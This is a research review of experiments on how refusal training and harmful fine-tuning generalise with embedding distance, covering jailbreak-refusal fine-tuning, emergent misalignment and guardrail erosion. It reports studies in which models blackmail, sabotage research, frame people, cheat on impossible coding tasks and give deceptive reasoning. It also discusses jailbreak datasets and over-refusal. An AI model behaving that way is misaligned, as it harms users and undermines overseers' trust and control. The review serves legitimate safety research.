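Small numbers of bins also produce strong correlations by chance. With ten bins and no real relationship, a correlation stronger than 0.63 in either direction will appear about one time in 20. With five bins, the threshold is 0.88. The risk rises if the tester tries several bin sizes and reports the strongest correlation. Clusters also raise the risk, because a whole cluster may fall into one bin and shift its average.

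The tester should fix the bins in advance and state how many prompts and clusters each contains. The main analysis should use the unbinned results, for example by regressing each prompt's difference $d_i$ on its distance with a clustered standard error. A plot of binned averages can show the shape of the trend, but the correlation between those averages shouldn't be used to measure the strength of the relationship across individual prompts.

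## Whether distance predicts refusal after fine-tuning

If refusal training only teaches a model to recognise prompts like those it trained on, its effect should fade as test prompts get farther from them. There is a theoretical reason to expect some fading. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to give a response to one prompt also makes that response more likely on a related prompt, roughly in proportion to how similar the prompts are.

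The most direct test is in *The Evaluation Game*, where Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to refuse 47 jailbreaks, then tested them on 2,999 others. They ran the experiment to support an assumption in their model of the contest between evaluators and trainers, and they conclude that the training generalised only locally. Refusal fell with distance, steeply by one measure, but it is less clear what that measure captures.

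### Choosing 47 training prompts and 2,999 test prompts

The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a dataset introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). Language models produced its 82,728 disguised requests by rewriting plain harmful requests with two to seven jailbreak tactics each. Wang's slides about the experiment, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (2026), include an example that asks for weaknesses in government financial databases. It is laid out like a data file, with fields for a hacker character, a simulated setting and a justification.

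With 47 training prompts picked at random, few test prompts might have been close to any of them. Wang and colleagues therefore picked prompts from crowded regions of the dataset:

1. They embedded every disguised request with each of the three models, using five kinds of embedding.
2. For each model and embedding, they sorted the prompts into eight clusters with k-means.
3. From each cluster, they took the prompt with the smallest cosine distance to its 50th nearest neighbour.
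4. For each model, they kept the two kinds of embedding in which these prompts had the closest neighbours.

Three models, two embeddings and eight clusters gave 48 prompts, of which one was a duplicate. All three models trained on the same 47.

The test panel consists of 2,116 close neighbours of the selected prompts, 384 prompts sampled at random from the remaining disguised requests, and 499 extra prompts at low distances. The researchers chose 87% of the panel for being close to the training prompts, so the average refusal rate on it doesn't estimate the rate on WildJailbreak as a whole.

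Some test prompts may also contain the same underlying request as a training prompt. WildJailbreak has 82,728 disguised requests but only 50,050 plain harmful ones, so some disguised requests must be versions of the same plain request. The researchers kept the 47 training prompts out of the panel but describe no check for other versions of the same requests. The model may have refused more often close to the training prompts partly because it had already seen some of those requests in another disguise.

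### Training the models and scoring their responses

The researchers used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. In the main runs these matrices had rank 1, the lowest possible. They trained each model on 1,600 examples, so each of the 47 prompts appeared about 34 times.

The researchers measured each test prompt's Euclidean distance to its nearest training prompt and rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1 across the panel. They did this with three embeddings from the model before fine-tuning: the last token's hidden state, the average over all tokens, and the leading singular vector.

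For each test prompt, the researchers drew ten responses from the original model and ten from the fine-tuned one, at temperature 0.7 with a 256-token limit. A larger model, Olmo-3.1-32B, labelled each response as refused, complied or ambiguous. They discarded the ambiguous responses, along with any prompt for which either model gave only ambiguous responses.

| Model | Prompts scored | Refusal before | Refusal after | Change, in points |
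|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,876 | 29.9% | 80.8% | +50.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 2,892 | 12.1% | 85.6% | +73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,717 | 28.5% | 73.6% | +45.1 |

Mistral's low starting rate is plausible. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), the same model refused only 16% to 18% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench.

Fine-tuning can also raise refusal by damaging a model, so the researchers ran three checks. Accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions changed by at most two points, perplexity on ordinary text changed by less than 5%, and no model refused more than one of 30 harmless requests. The first two results are good evidence that the models still worked normally, but the third is much weaker evidence about over-refusal.

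### Five curves and a score for comparing them

To relate refusal to distance, Wang and colleagues fitted five curves to each model's results after training:

- a flat line, meaning that refusal doesn't depend on distance
- a sloping straight line
- a plateau followed by a slope
- a near plateau, a slope and a far plateau
- two straight segments that meet at a bend

The curve with two plateaus is the easiest to interpret. At distance $z$, the probability of refusal is

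$$p(z)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{near}} & \text{if } z\le z_1\\[4pt] p_{\text{near}}+\dfrac{z-z_1}{z_2-z_1}\,(p_{\text{far}}-p_{\text{near}}) & \text{if } z_1<z<z_2\\[4pt] p_{\text{far}} & \text{if } z\ge z_2\end{cases}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the distances at which the slope starts and ends. The far plateau can be higher or lower than the near one, so the curve doesn't assume that refusal falls.

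The researchers compared the curves using WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}=-2\sum_i(\ell_i-c_i)$$

For prompt $i$, $\ell_i$ is the log probability of the observed number of refusals under the curve, and $c_i$ is a penalty for flexibility. Lower WAIC scores are better. The researchers measure the evidence against a flat line by subtracting the best curve's WAIC from the flat line's, and they treat a difference above 2 as substantial.

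If a model refuses a distant prompt in two of ten responses, the probability of that result is about 0.00007 under a flat line at 80% and 0.23 under a curve that has fallen to 30%. Ignoring the penalty, that one prompt puts the curve 16 points ahead of the line.

### Refusal near and far from the training prompts

These are the results of the main runs. The plateaus come from the two-plateau curve, even where another curve fitted slightly better.

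| Model | Embedding | Near plateau | Far plateau | Evidence against a flat line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Last token | 89% | 49% | 738 |
| Llama | Average over tokens | 93% | 52% | 877 |
| Llama | Singular vector | 100% | 22% | 5,507 |
| Mistral | Last token | 90% | 68% | 841 |
| Mistral | Average over tokens | 86% | 58% | 6.7 |
| Mistral | Singular vector | 96% | 57% | 3,667 |
| Qwen | Last token | 80% | 46% | 619 |
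| Qwen | Average over tokens | 74% | 44% | 110 |
| Qwen | Singular vector | 87% | 26% | 5,391 |

Refusal was lower far from the training prompts in all nine rows, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the embedding. For the same Mistral responses, that strength was 3,667 with the singular vector and 6.7 with the average over tokens. With the average, the plateau in Mistral's refusal rate near the training prompts is almost equal to its overall rate of 85.6%, so very few prompts can lie beyond the drop.

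The researchers show the singular vector in their main figure because it gave the strongest results, and report the other two in an appendix. On its own, the main figure makes distance look like a better predictor of refusal than it is. The last token, with drops of 40, 22 and 34 points, is probably a fairer guide to the size of the effect.

In a second set of runs, the added matrices had rank 2, and Llama and Mistral trained on 800 examples instead of 1,600. With the singular vector, refusal fell from 98% to 21% in Llama, from 90% to 56% in Mistral and from 98% to 32% in Qwen. With the average over tokens, Qwen's best-fitting curve peaked at middle distances, and its far end was about as likely to be above its near end as below it. These runs show that the main pattern doesn't depend on one LoRA setting, but it could still depend on the training prompts, test panel or random seed, which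 stayed the same.

### Why the WAIC differences overstate the evidence

The statistical model assumes that all prompts at the same distance have the same probability of refusal, but a language model may refuse one prompt in all ten responses and an equally distant one in none. Ten responses to one prompt therefore provide much less information than one response to each of ten prompts, although the calculation treats them as equivalent.

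The design effect gives a rough idea of how much the correlation between responses to the same prompt matters. If that correlation were 0.6, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. Dividing Mistral's WAIC differences by 6.4 would leave about 573 for the singular vector and 1.0 for the average over tokens. The first is still very large, but the second is below the researchers' threshold. Giving each prompt its own random shift in the statistical model would account for the correlation properly.

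WAIC differences also have sampling error. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) shows how to calculate approximate standard errors for them and recommends a form of leave-one-out cross-validation as more robust when a few observations have a large influence. Wang and colleagues report the differences without standard errors.

A large difference also doesn't mean that distance predicts individual responses well, because the score grows with the number of prompts. The paper's abstract calls refusal "highly correlated" with distance, but no correlation is given for individual prompts. Each point in the main figure averages 100 to 150 prompts, which makes any trend look much tighter than it is for individual prompts.

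### Refusal after training is not the same as transfer

The curves show how often the fine-tuned models refuse, not how much training changed their refusal rate. If the original models already refused more of the prompts near the training set, a curve could fall with distance even if training had raised refusal equally at every distance. The researchers plot the original models' refusal rates by distance beside the fitted curves, but they fit no curve to those rates and report only their average. They say they modelled refusal after training so that the curves' names would match what readers see in the figure.

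The reported numbers still allow a partial check. A refusal rate can't rise by more than its final value, so a plateau of 22% far from the training data means that training raised refusal there by at most 22 percentage points.

| Model | Largest possible rise on the far plateau (singular vector) | Average rise over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22 points | 51 points |
| Mistral | 57 points | 74 points |
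| Qwen | 26 points | 45 points |

If the fitted plateaus are accurate, training raised refusal less on far prompts than on the full panel in all three models, whatever the original rates were. The original models' behaviour therefore can't explain the whole pattern. The argument fails for Llama and Qwen with the other two embeddings, because their far plateaus are all within about two points of the average rise.

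The far plateaus also suggest that "only local" is too strong a description of Mistral. It refused 57% of far prompts after training, compared with 12% of all prompts before. Unless the original Mistral refused far prompts several times as often as other prompts, training had a large effect on them too. "Only local" fits Llama and Qwen better, since their far plateaus are slightly below their average refusal rates before training.

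A smaller rise in percentage points on distant prompts doesn't prove that the training influenced them less. If training multiplied the odds of refusal by 20 on every prompt, a refusal rate of 30% would rise to 90%, but a rate of 1% would rise to only 17%. Distant prompts could therefore show a smaller rise because the model refused them less often before training. The researchers could check this with the responses they already have, by comparing near and distant prompts that had similar refusal rates before training.

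### What the singular vector may be measuring

The strongest results come from the embedding that is hardest to interpret. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied a peculiarity of language models: in the middle layers, the first token's hidden state can be hundreds or thousands of times as large as the others. They prove that the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of a prompt's hidden states satisfies

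$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

where $M$ is the squared magnitude of the first token's state, $R$ is the sum of the squared magnitudes of all the other states, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with the first. When $M$ is much larger than $R$, the leading singular vector has to point almost exactly along the first token's state.

That state contains almost no information about the prompt, because the first token in a chat model is normally a fixed formatting marker and its state can't depend on later tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) confirms that beyond a certain early layer, the first token's state points in almost the same direction for every input. The singular vectors of two prompts may therefore differ only in how far the remaining tokens tilt them away from this shared direction.

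The tilt can depend on prompt length. In a simplified two-dimensional example, the first token's state is (100, 0) and every other token's state is (1, 1). With 100 other tokens, the singular vector tilts by about 0.6 degrees from the first token's direction. With 400, it tilts by about 2.3 degrees, although the added tokens have the same state as the other 100. Rescaling the distances to run from 0 to 1 would hide how small these differences are. A "far" prompt might then be one much longer or shorter than any of the 47 training prompts.

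Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all layers before computing the singular vector, so very large states in the middle layers would probably dominate the result. The experiment didn't test this conjecture. Two easy checks would be to correlate distance with prompt length and to recompute the singular vector without the first token. If distance no longer predicted refusal in the second check, the effect would depend little on the content of the prompts.

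Averaging over tokens has its own problem, because the result depends on text length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's state as a shared vector plus random noise. Averaging over $n$ tokens shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so the averages for longer texts lie closer to the shared vector and therefore to each other. In their model, two 50-token prompts would on average be 2.8 times as far apart in Euclidean distance as two 400-token prompts, whatever their content. In Mistral-7B, length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations.

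Prompt format could also produce the pattern. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* finds that safety fine-tuning is highly specific to the format of its examples. If few of the 47 training prompts were laid out as data files, prompts with that layout might be far from the training set and rarely refused. This would still be a failure to generalise, but a developer would fix it by adding new formats rather than new topics to the training data.

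### The sign of the singular vector

A singular vector with the wrong sign can make two nearly identical prompts look almost as far apart as possible. Wang and colleagues guard against this in the refusal experiment by orienting each vector towards the prompt's average hidden state. But in a footnote about another experiment in the same paper, they acknowledge that their method for choosing the sign can fail, and they leave a more stable rule for later work. That experiment measured whether a change to a prompt and its reversal moved the embedding in opposite directions. The measure should be close to 1, but with the singular vector it was −1.00 for Llama and Qwen, and −0.85 for Mistral.

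It isn't clear whether the problem affects the refusal results, because the paper describes the vector slightly differently in the two experiments. Random sign errors would mostly hide a relationship between distance and refusal, but errors that were more common for prompts of certain lengths or formats could create one by making all such prompts look far away. The researchers could remove the ambiguity by refitting the curves with a distance that ignores the sign, such as $\sqrt{2-2|x\cdot y|}$ for unit vectors $x$ and $y$.

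### Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks

The check for over-refusal used 30 undisguised requests, of which the model refused one. The true refusal rate for such requests could still be as high as about 17%. More seriously, a model trained on jailbreaks may learn to refuse anything that looks like one, and undisguised requests can't test for that.

This has happened in other experiments with the same dataset. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on safe responses to harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Refusal of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. Training on ordinary harmless prompts instead raised this rate by only 8 to 10 points, so the jailbreaks caused most of the increase. Refusal of plain harmless prompts also rose, from 4.5% to 32–36%, an increase that a test of 30 prompts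 would probably have detected.

*WildTeaming at Scale* shows how a test of plain requests could miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts. A Llama 2 model whose only safety training data were disguised harmful requests refused 54.8% of disguised harmless prompts, but just 7.2% of plain harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

Over-refusal can also decrease with distance from the training prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, a fine-tuned Llama model refused harmless phrases from its harmful training prompts less often as rewording made them less similar to those prompts. To distinguish this decrease from weaker recognition of harm, Wang and colleagues would also need refusal rates for harmless prompts at each distance. They could have used the 78,706 disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

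### One judge and one set of training prompts

Wang and colleagues used a single judge because they found that smaller judges and phrase-matching rules missed soft refusals in ways that could depend on distance from the training prompts. They say Olmo agreed best with human spot checks, but they don't report its accuracy separately for prompts near and far from the training prompts. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that measured jailbreak success can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

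Judge error is unlikely to explain the largest drops. If Llama's true refusal rate were 100% on both plateaus under the singular vector, Olmo would have to be misclassifying more than three-quarters of the far responses as compliance. Error could more easily account for part of a smaller drop, such as Mistral's 22-point drop with the last token. The 256-token limit adds uncertainty, since a response that opens with a long warning might comply only after the cut-off.

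Discarding ambiguous responses could also bias the curves. This removed 282 prompts for Qwen, about 9% of the panel. If evasive answers were more common far from the training prompts, the far prompts that remained would be unrepresentative. A response without a refusal also isn't necessarily harmful. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a refusal detector and a safety classifier disagreed on about 11% of responses to harmful prompts, mostly because the classifier rated a response safe even though it contained no explicit refusal.

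All six runs used the same random seed. Changing the seed might move the plateaus by several points, as it did for over-refusal in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiments, but it probably wouldn't remove drops of 39 to 78 points.

Using only one set of training prompts is a greater concern. The 47 prompts came from the most crowded parts of WildJailbreak, so the near test prompts are typical of the dataset, while more of the far ones are probably unusual. Typical jailbreaks may be easier to learn to refuse, whatever the training prompts are. All three models would then show the same decline, because they share the training prompts and the test panel.

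### Evidence from other experiments

The experiment was published in May 2026, and no replication seems to have appeared since. One related result looks like evidence against a steep decline. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, reports an experiment that fine-tuned older models to see how much exposure to benchmark data improves their scores. Attack success fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and by 26.1% on a new set of harmful goals chosen to have little similarity to HarmBench in wording or meaning.

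The two findings may be compatible. The new set changed what the attacker wanted, but the ways of disguising the request may have stayed much the same. In WildJailbreak, distance reflects both the request and its disguise. Refusal might generalise well to new requests in familiar disguises but poorly to new disguises, which would also explain why format matters so much. Testing this would require varying requests and disguises separately.

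### What a larger replication should vary

The most useful change would be to train on several sets of prompts and use the same test panel for all of them. Each test prompt would then be close to some training sets and far from others, so researchers could separate the effect of distance from how easy the prompt is to refuse. With two training sets, the rise in refusal might look like this invented example:

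| | Trained on set A | Trained on set B |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts near A | +70 points | +30 points |
| Test prompts near B | +25 points | +65 points |

Here, training on nearby prompts adds 40 points in both rows. If the prompts near A were merely easier to learn, their refusal rate would rise by about the same amount after either kind of training.

Researchers should also vary the number of training prompts. Repeating 47 prompts 34 times each strongly favours memorisation, and developers normally use far more prompts. Researchers could compare 47, 500 and 5,000 prompts while keeping the total number of training examples the same. Larger sets would also bring test prompts closer to their nearest training prompt, so researchers would need to check whether refusal still falls at a given distance.

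They should also vary the total amount of training. In preliminary, shorter runs, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen's refusal rate rose by at most two points with up to 800 examples, but by about 45 points with 1,600, the most they tried. More training might also raise refusal on far prompts. At 1,600 examples, increasing the rank from 1 to 2 raised Qwen's plateau on far prompts from 26% to 32%.

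*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) is a good example of how to repeat runs. It used five seeds to study how training on mathematics weakens refusal, each with a new sample of training data and new starting values for the added weights. Within a seed, every method used the same data, so differences between methods couldn't come from the sample.

Researchers replicating the experiment should choose the main embedding in advance, preferably one from a separate sentence-embedding model, and report whether length and format explain the distances. They should include harmless jailbreak-style prompts at every distance and have people check a sample of the judge's labels at both near and far distances. Newer and larger models would be worth adding, since all three in the original experiment date from 2024.

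The test would require a modest amount of computing. The researchers estimate that each run takes up to an hour of training, two to three hours to generate responses and one to two hours to judge them. Ten training sets, five seeds and three models would require 150 runs, or at most about 900 GPU-hours.

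## Whether distance predicts the spread of other trained behaviours

In the refusal experiment on three models, trained refusal weakened as prompts got further from the training prompts. If fine-tuning generally works that way, distance should also predict how far other behaviours spread, including harmful ones. The most direct evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first known case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and it then suggested violence as a quick way to make money.

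Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported training that improved a model's behaviour in situations that look quite different from the training data.

### Harmful answers near and far from the training data

Li and colleagues fine-tuned six open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on four harmful datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They ran 12 of the 24 possible combinations of model and dataset. They then sampled 2,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Some prompts, such as a request to translate a sentence, leave little room for a harmful answer, so they gave each prompt to a small model instructed to be evil and kept the 822 that drew a clearly harmful response.

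For each combination of model and dataset, they took five steps:

1. They ran the training and test prompts through the model before fine-tuning and recorded the last token's hidden state.
2. They calculated the cosine distance from each test prompt to the average of the training prompts.
3. They fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answer to each test prompt from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).
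4. They sorted the test prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20, and averaged the scores in each bin.
5. They calculated the correlation between distance and harmfulness across the bins.

The main measure was the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values. It would be −1 if every bin had a lower average score than the bin before it. The correlation was negative in all 12 combinations and averaged −0.73. It averaged −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern appeared only with the harmful training.

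### How much the correlation shows

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation across bins was almost the same, at −0.72. By the binning calculation given earlier, that corresponds to about −0.22 across individual prompts, so distance would account for about 5% of the variation in harmfulness.

The figure also comes from the layer where the correlation was strongest. Choosing that layer exaggerates the result but can't explain all of it, since with about 42 bins a correlation beyond 0.30 in either direction is unlikely to arise by chance. This choice also exaggerates the contrast with the original models, because the researchers chose each layer for its performance after training. Li and colleagues plot the other layers and find the negative relationship at many of them, but don't give an average.

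Filtering the prompts made little difference. On all 2,000 prompts, the correlations for the four models trained on insecure code ranged from −0.64 to −0.86 and averaged −0.75.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure how steeply harmfulness falls. If the average score declined steadily from 60 in the nearest bin to 50 in the farthest, the correlation would be −1, yet the harmful behaviour would have spread almost everywhere. To claim that the effect is local, researchers would have to show that scores far from the training data are about the same as before training.

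The scores are noisy. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.60 with a human's on 200 responses, and at about the same level with those of two other AI judges. Random errors would weaken the relationship with distance for single prompts. But if the judge tended to rate bad advice more harshly than other bad answers, that bias could strengthen the relationship for the three advice datasets.

Li and colleagues also made models behave badly without fine-tuning, either by telling them to be evil or by showing them eight examples of evil answers. They measured each prompt's distance from the insecure code as before:

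| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

The researchers conclude from the averages that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to a generally evil persona, but the results for individual models complicate this. Olmo's correlation was as strong when it was merely told to be evil as when it was fine-tuned, and Gemma's was strong in the opposite direction. A prompt's distance from the insecure code must therefore be related to something else about the prompt that affects how harmful the answer is. A single correlation of −0.7 is weak evidence that the effects of fine-tuning spread locally, since correlations of that size can arise without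 it.

The consistent sign across 12 combinations is better evidence, but the combinations aren't independent tests, because they all use the same prompts and eight use the advice datasets, which lie close together.

### Format, paraphrases and random tokens

Open-ended prompts leave more room for harm and lie closer to the three advice datasets, so open-endedness could produce the correlation in the eight combinations that use those datasets. It can't be the full explanation, because harmfulness also fell with distance from the insecure code, and open-ended prompts were not clearly closer to that dataset. Comparing equally open-ended prompts would show how much of the advice results open-endedness accounts for.

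The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, trying to keep the content the same. They did the same with a dataset of odd aesthetic preferences, such as an assistant's fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on the code versions gave an average of 52.5% fewer misaligned answers to eight general questions. This fits the idea that behaviour spreads locally, since the questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks. But it also suggests that much of the distance between training data and test questions is a difference in format. The rewriting may also have changed the content slightly, because a function that wrongly bars someone from giving blood is less obviously bad advice than a sentence telling them they can't.

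Distance failed to predict harmfulness when the researchers changed a question's wording without changing its meaning. The random tokens that greatly shifted the hidden states also had a large effect on the answers. Across 200 versions of each of the eight questions, the average spread in harmfulness was 52 to 74 points. In the three models they analysed further, the correlation between distance and harmfulness across these versions was only −0.06 to −0.12. For paraphrases, it ranged from −0.23 to +0.07.

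A direction fitted to the model's behaviour did better. Let $x_i$ be the original model's hidden state for prompt $i$, averaged over its response, let $\mu$ be the average of such states for the training data, and let $y_i$ be the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answer. The researchers found the vector

$$v=\arg\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((x_i-\mu)\cdot w-y_i\big)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

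using the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts, where $\alpha$ penalises large coefficients. The prediction for a new prompt $x$ is $(x-\mu)\cdot v$. Distance treats a move of a given size the same way whatever its direction, while this formula gives more weight to directions that went with harmful answers. Its correlations with harmfulness were 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. These are again correlations between bins.

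Unlike distance, the fitted direction cannot predict before training where a behaviour will spread, because it requires hundreds of scored answers from the fine-tuned model. A tester could still use it after training to find other prompts on which the model is likely to fail.

### Prompts that are vulnerable whatever the training

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. Before the harmful training, they measured how strongly the hidden state for each test prompt pointed along 150 random directions. A regression on these measurements predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after training.

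That is well above the 5% implied for distance, but the comparison isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues averaged 50 or 100 answers per prompt, so their scores were less noisy. More importantly, the 150 numbers contain no information about the training data. They may mostly identify prompts that tend to draw bad answers after any harmful training. In line with this, prompts that drew worse answers from the pretrained model also tended to draw worse answers after the harmful training, with a correlation of about 0.3. The training data mattered too, since different datasets led to different scores on the same prompts.

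A second analysis did use the training data. The researchers found the 128 main directions in which the training prompts' hidden states varied, and measured how much of each test prompt's hidden state lay within them. The greater this overlap, the more the test prompt's hidden state changed like those of the training prompts during fine-tuning. At a middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity when the researchers used the last token, but only 25% when they averaged over tokens. Overlap with random directions explained 9% or less. This is good evidence that fine-tuning has similar internal effects on similar prompts. However, the analysis covers only three combinations of model, training data and test set, and it measured changes in hidden states, not in how harmful the answers were.

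### Advice to users and the model's own conduct

If behaviour spread only to nearby prompts, the best way to improve conduct in a given situation would be to train on cases like it. Kutasov and colleagues found otherwise when they tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing others for crimes in fictional dilemmas. These were the results, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma:

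| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible. In the test, the model itself has a goal, tools and an opportunity to do wrong. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. As noted earlier, training on dilemmas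 similar to those in the test did not improve results on separate audits.

The researchers call the advice data much farther out of distribution than the similar dilemmas, but they judged this from the content and did not measure distance. The two kinds of data may be closer than they look. The researchers started the advice prompts from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Many users in these prompts could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, which is much the same temptation as in the test.

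The responses differed as well as the prompts. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The model wrote the good responses to the similar dilemmas with a short added instruction about ethics, but without this rewriting. The experiment therefore shows that training on prompts of a rather different kind can change conduct a great deal if the responses are good enough, but not that distant prompts are better than near ones.

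Anthropic also trained models on documents that weren't conversations. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail or similar dilemmas.

### Health training and conduct outside health

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test at OpenAI, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The researchers wrote scoring criteria for 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. For one model, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with health conversations scored on these traits. They trained a baseline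 model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing.

They then compared the two models on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The health-trained model did better on 17 of them, and its average gain was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, as was one decline. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, the health-trained model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

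In the reverse test, training on the same traits without any health or science conversations also improved scores on health evaluations. Shared subject matter therefore can't explain the gains, but the scoring criteria could, because a model rewarded for being truthful about medicines is learning something that also applies to honest programming. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the tests may share underlying traits with the training data, and treat this as part of their hypothesis. They did not measure the distance between training and test prompts.

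A further control shows that the reward mattered. The researchers trained another model on conversations from all 12 domains in their dataset, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. On ten representative evaluations, it made no significant gain over the baseline, while a model rewarded for the beneficial traits on the same conversations improved significantly on seven.

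Some of the improvement may come from more cautious answers. The model trained on all domains refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday prompts, up from 1.5%. When the researchers compared only prompts that both models answered, the all-domain model's advantage at avoiding deceptive reasoning disappeared (−0.003), but its advantage on the impossible programming tasks remained large (+0.218). They don't report this comparison for the health-only model. The published error bars don't include variation between training runs.

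### When later training resembles the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied a separate question, whether safety training lasts through later fine-tuning for another purpose. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, they asked whether safeguards weaken more when the later training data resemble the original safety data. The distance here is between two training sets, rather than between a training set and a test prompt.

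The researchers started with models that had no safety training and a collection of about 7,700 harmful prompts paired with safe responses. For each later task, they picked the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task's data, the same number of least similar examples, and a random selection. They trained a separate model on each selection, fine-tuned it on the later task, and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. They measured similarity as the cosine between the hidden states at the end of each response, so it reflected responses as well as prompts.

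Models with the most similar safety data usually ended up less safe. These are the results for 5,000 safety examples in Llama-2 models:

| Later training | 7B, most similar | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests for lists | 74.3% | 71.7% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 67.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| General instructions | 44.7% | 39.7% | 52.8% | 48.7% |
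| Summaries of chats | 39.0% | 35.7% | 80.3% | 70.0% |

The second row has an exception, since the 7B model with the least similar safety data was slightly less safe. Most of the other gaps are small, but Hsiung and colleagues found a 20-point gap in a Gemma model with 1,000 safety examples.

Part of the difference between the 13B models existed before the later training. At that point, they gave unsafe answers to an average of 16.7% of requests with the most similar safety data and 10.3% with the least similar. That gap of about six points could account for much of the ten-point gap after training on chat summaries. The 7B models were almost equal before the later training, at 7.0% and 6.7%, so their later gaps are clearer evidence of erosion. However, those gaps are only three to five points when the model with the least similar data was safer.

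If the effect is real, it fits the local explanation, because later training would most strongly overwrite behaviour learned from similar examples. But it doesn't show how far the safety behaviour had spread before the later training. Developers could also face a trade-off, because safety examples similar to the harmful requests that users will send may produce the most reliable refusals, while examples similar to a customer's own fine-tuning data may produce refusals that don't last.

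### Local spread or shared traits

There are two main ways to read these experiments. On the local reading, fine-tuning mainly changes a model's answers to prompts whose hidden states are close to those of the training prompts. On the shared-trait reading, it changes a general tendency, such as honesty, or teaches reasons that the model applies wherever they are relevant. Two prompts can then be far apart in subject, format and wording and still be affected together. The readings predict different results:

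| Change to the experiment | Local reading | Shared-trait reading |
|---|---|---|
| Move the training prompts farther from the test, keeping responses of the same kind | The effect shrinks | The effect changes little if the prompts involve the same trait |
| Keep the training prompts but give better reasons in the responses | Most of the gain is nearby | The gain reaches distant prompts |
| Compare equally distant test prompts, only some of which involve the trait | All change by similar amounts | Mainly those that involve the trait change |

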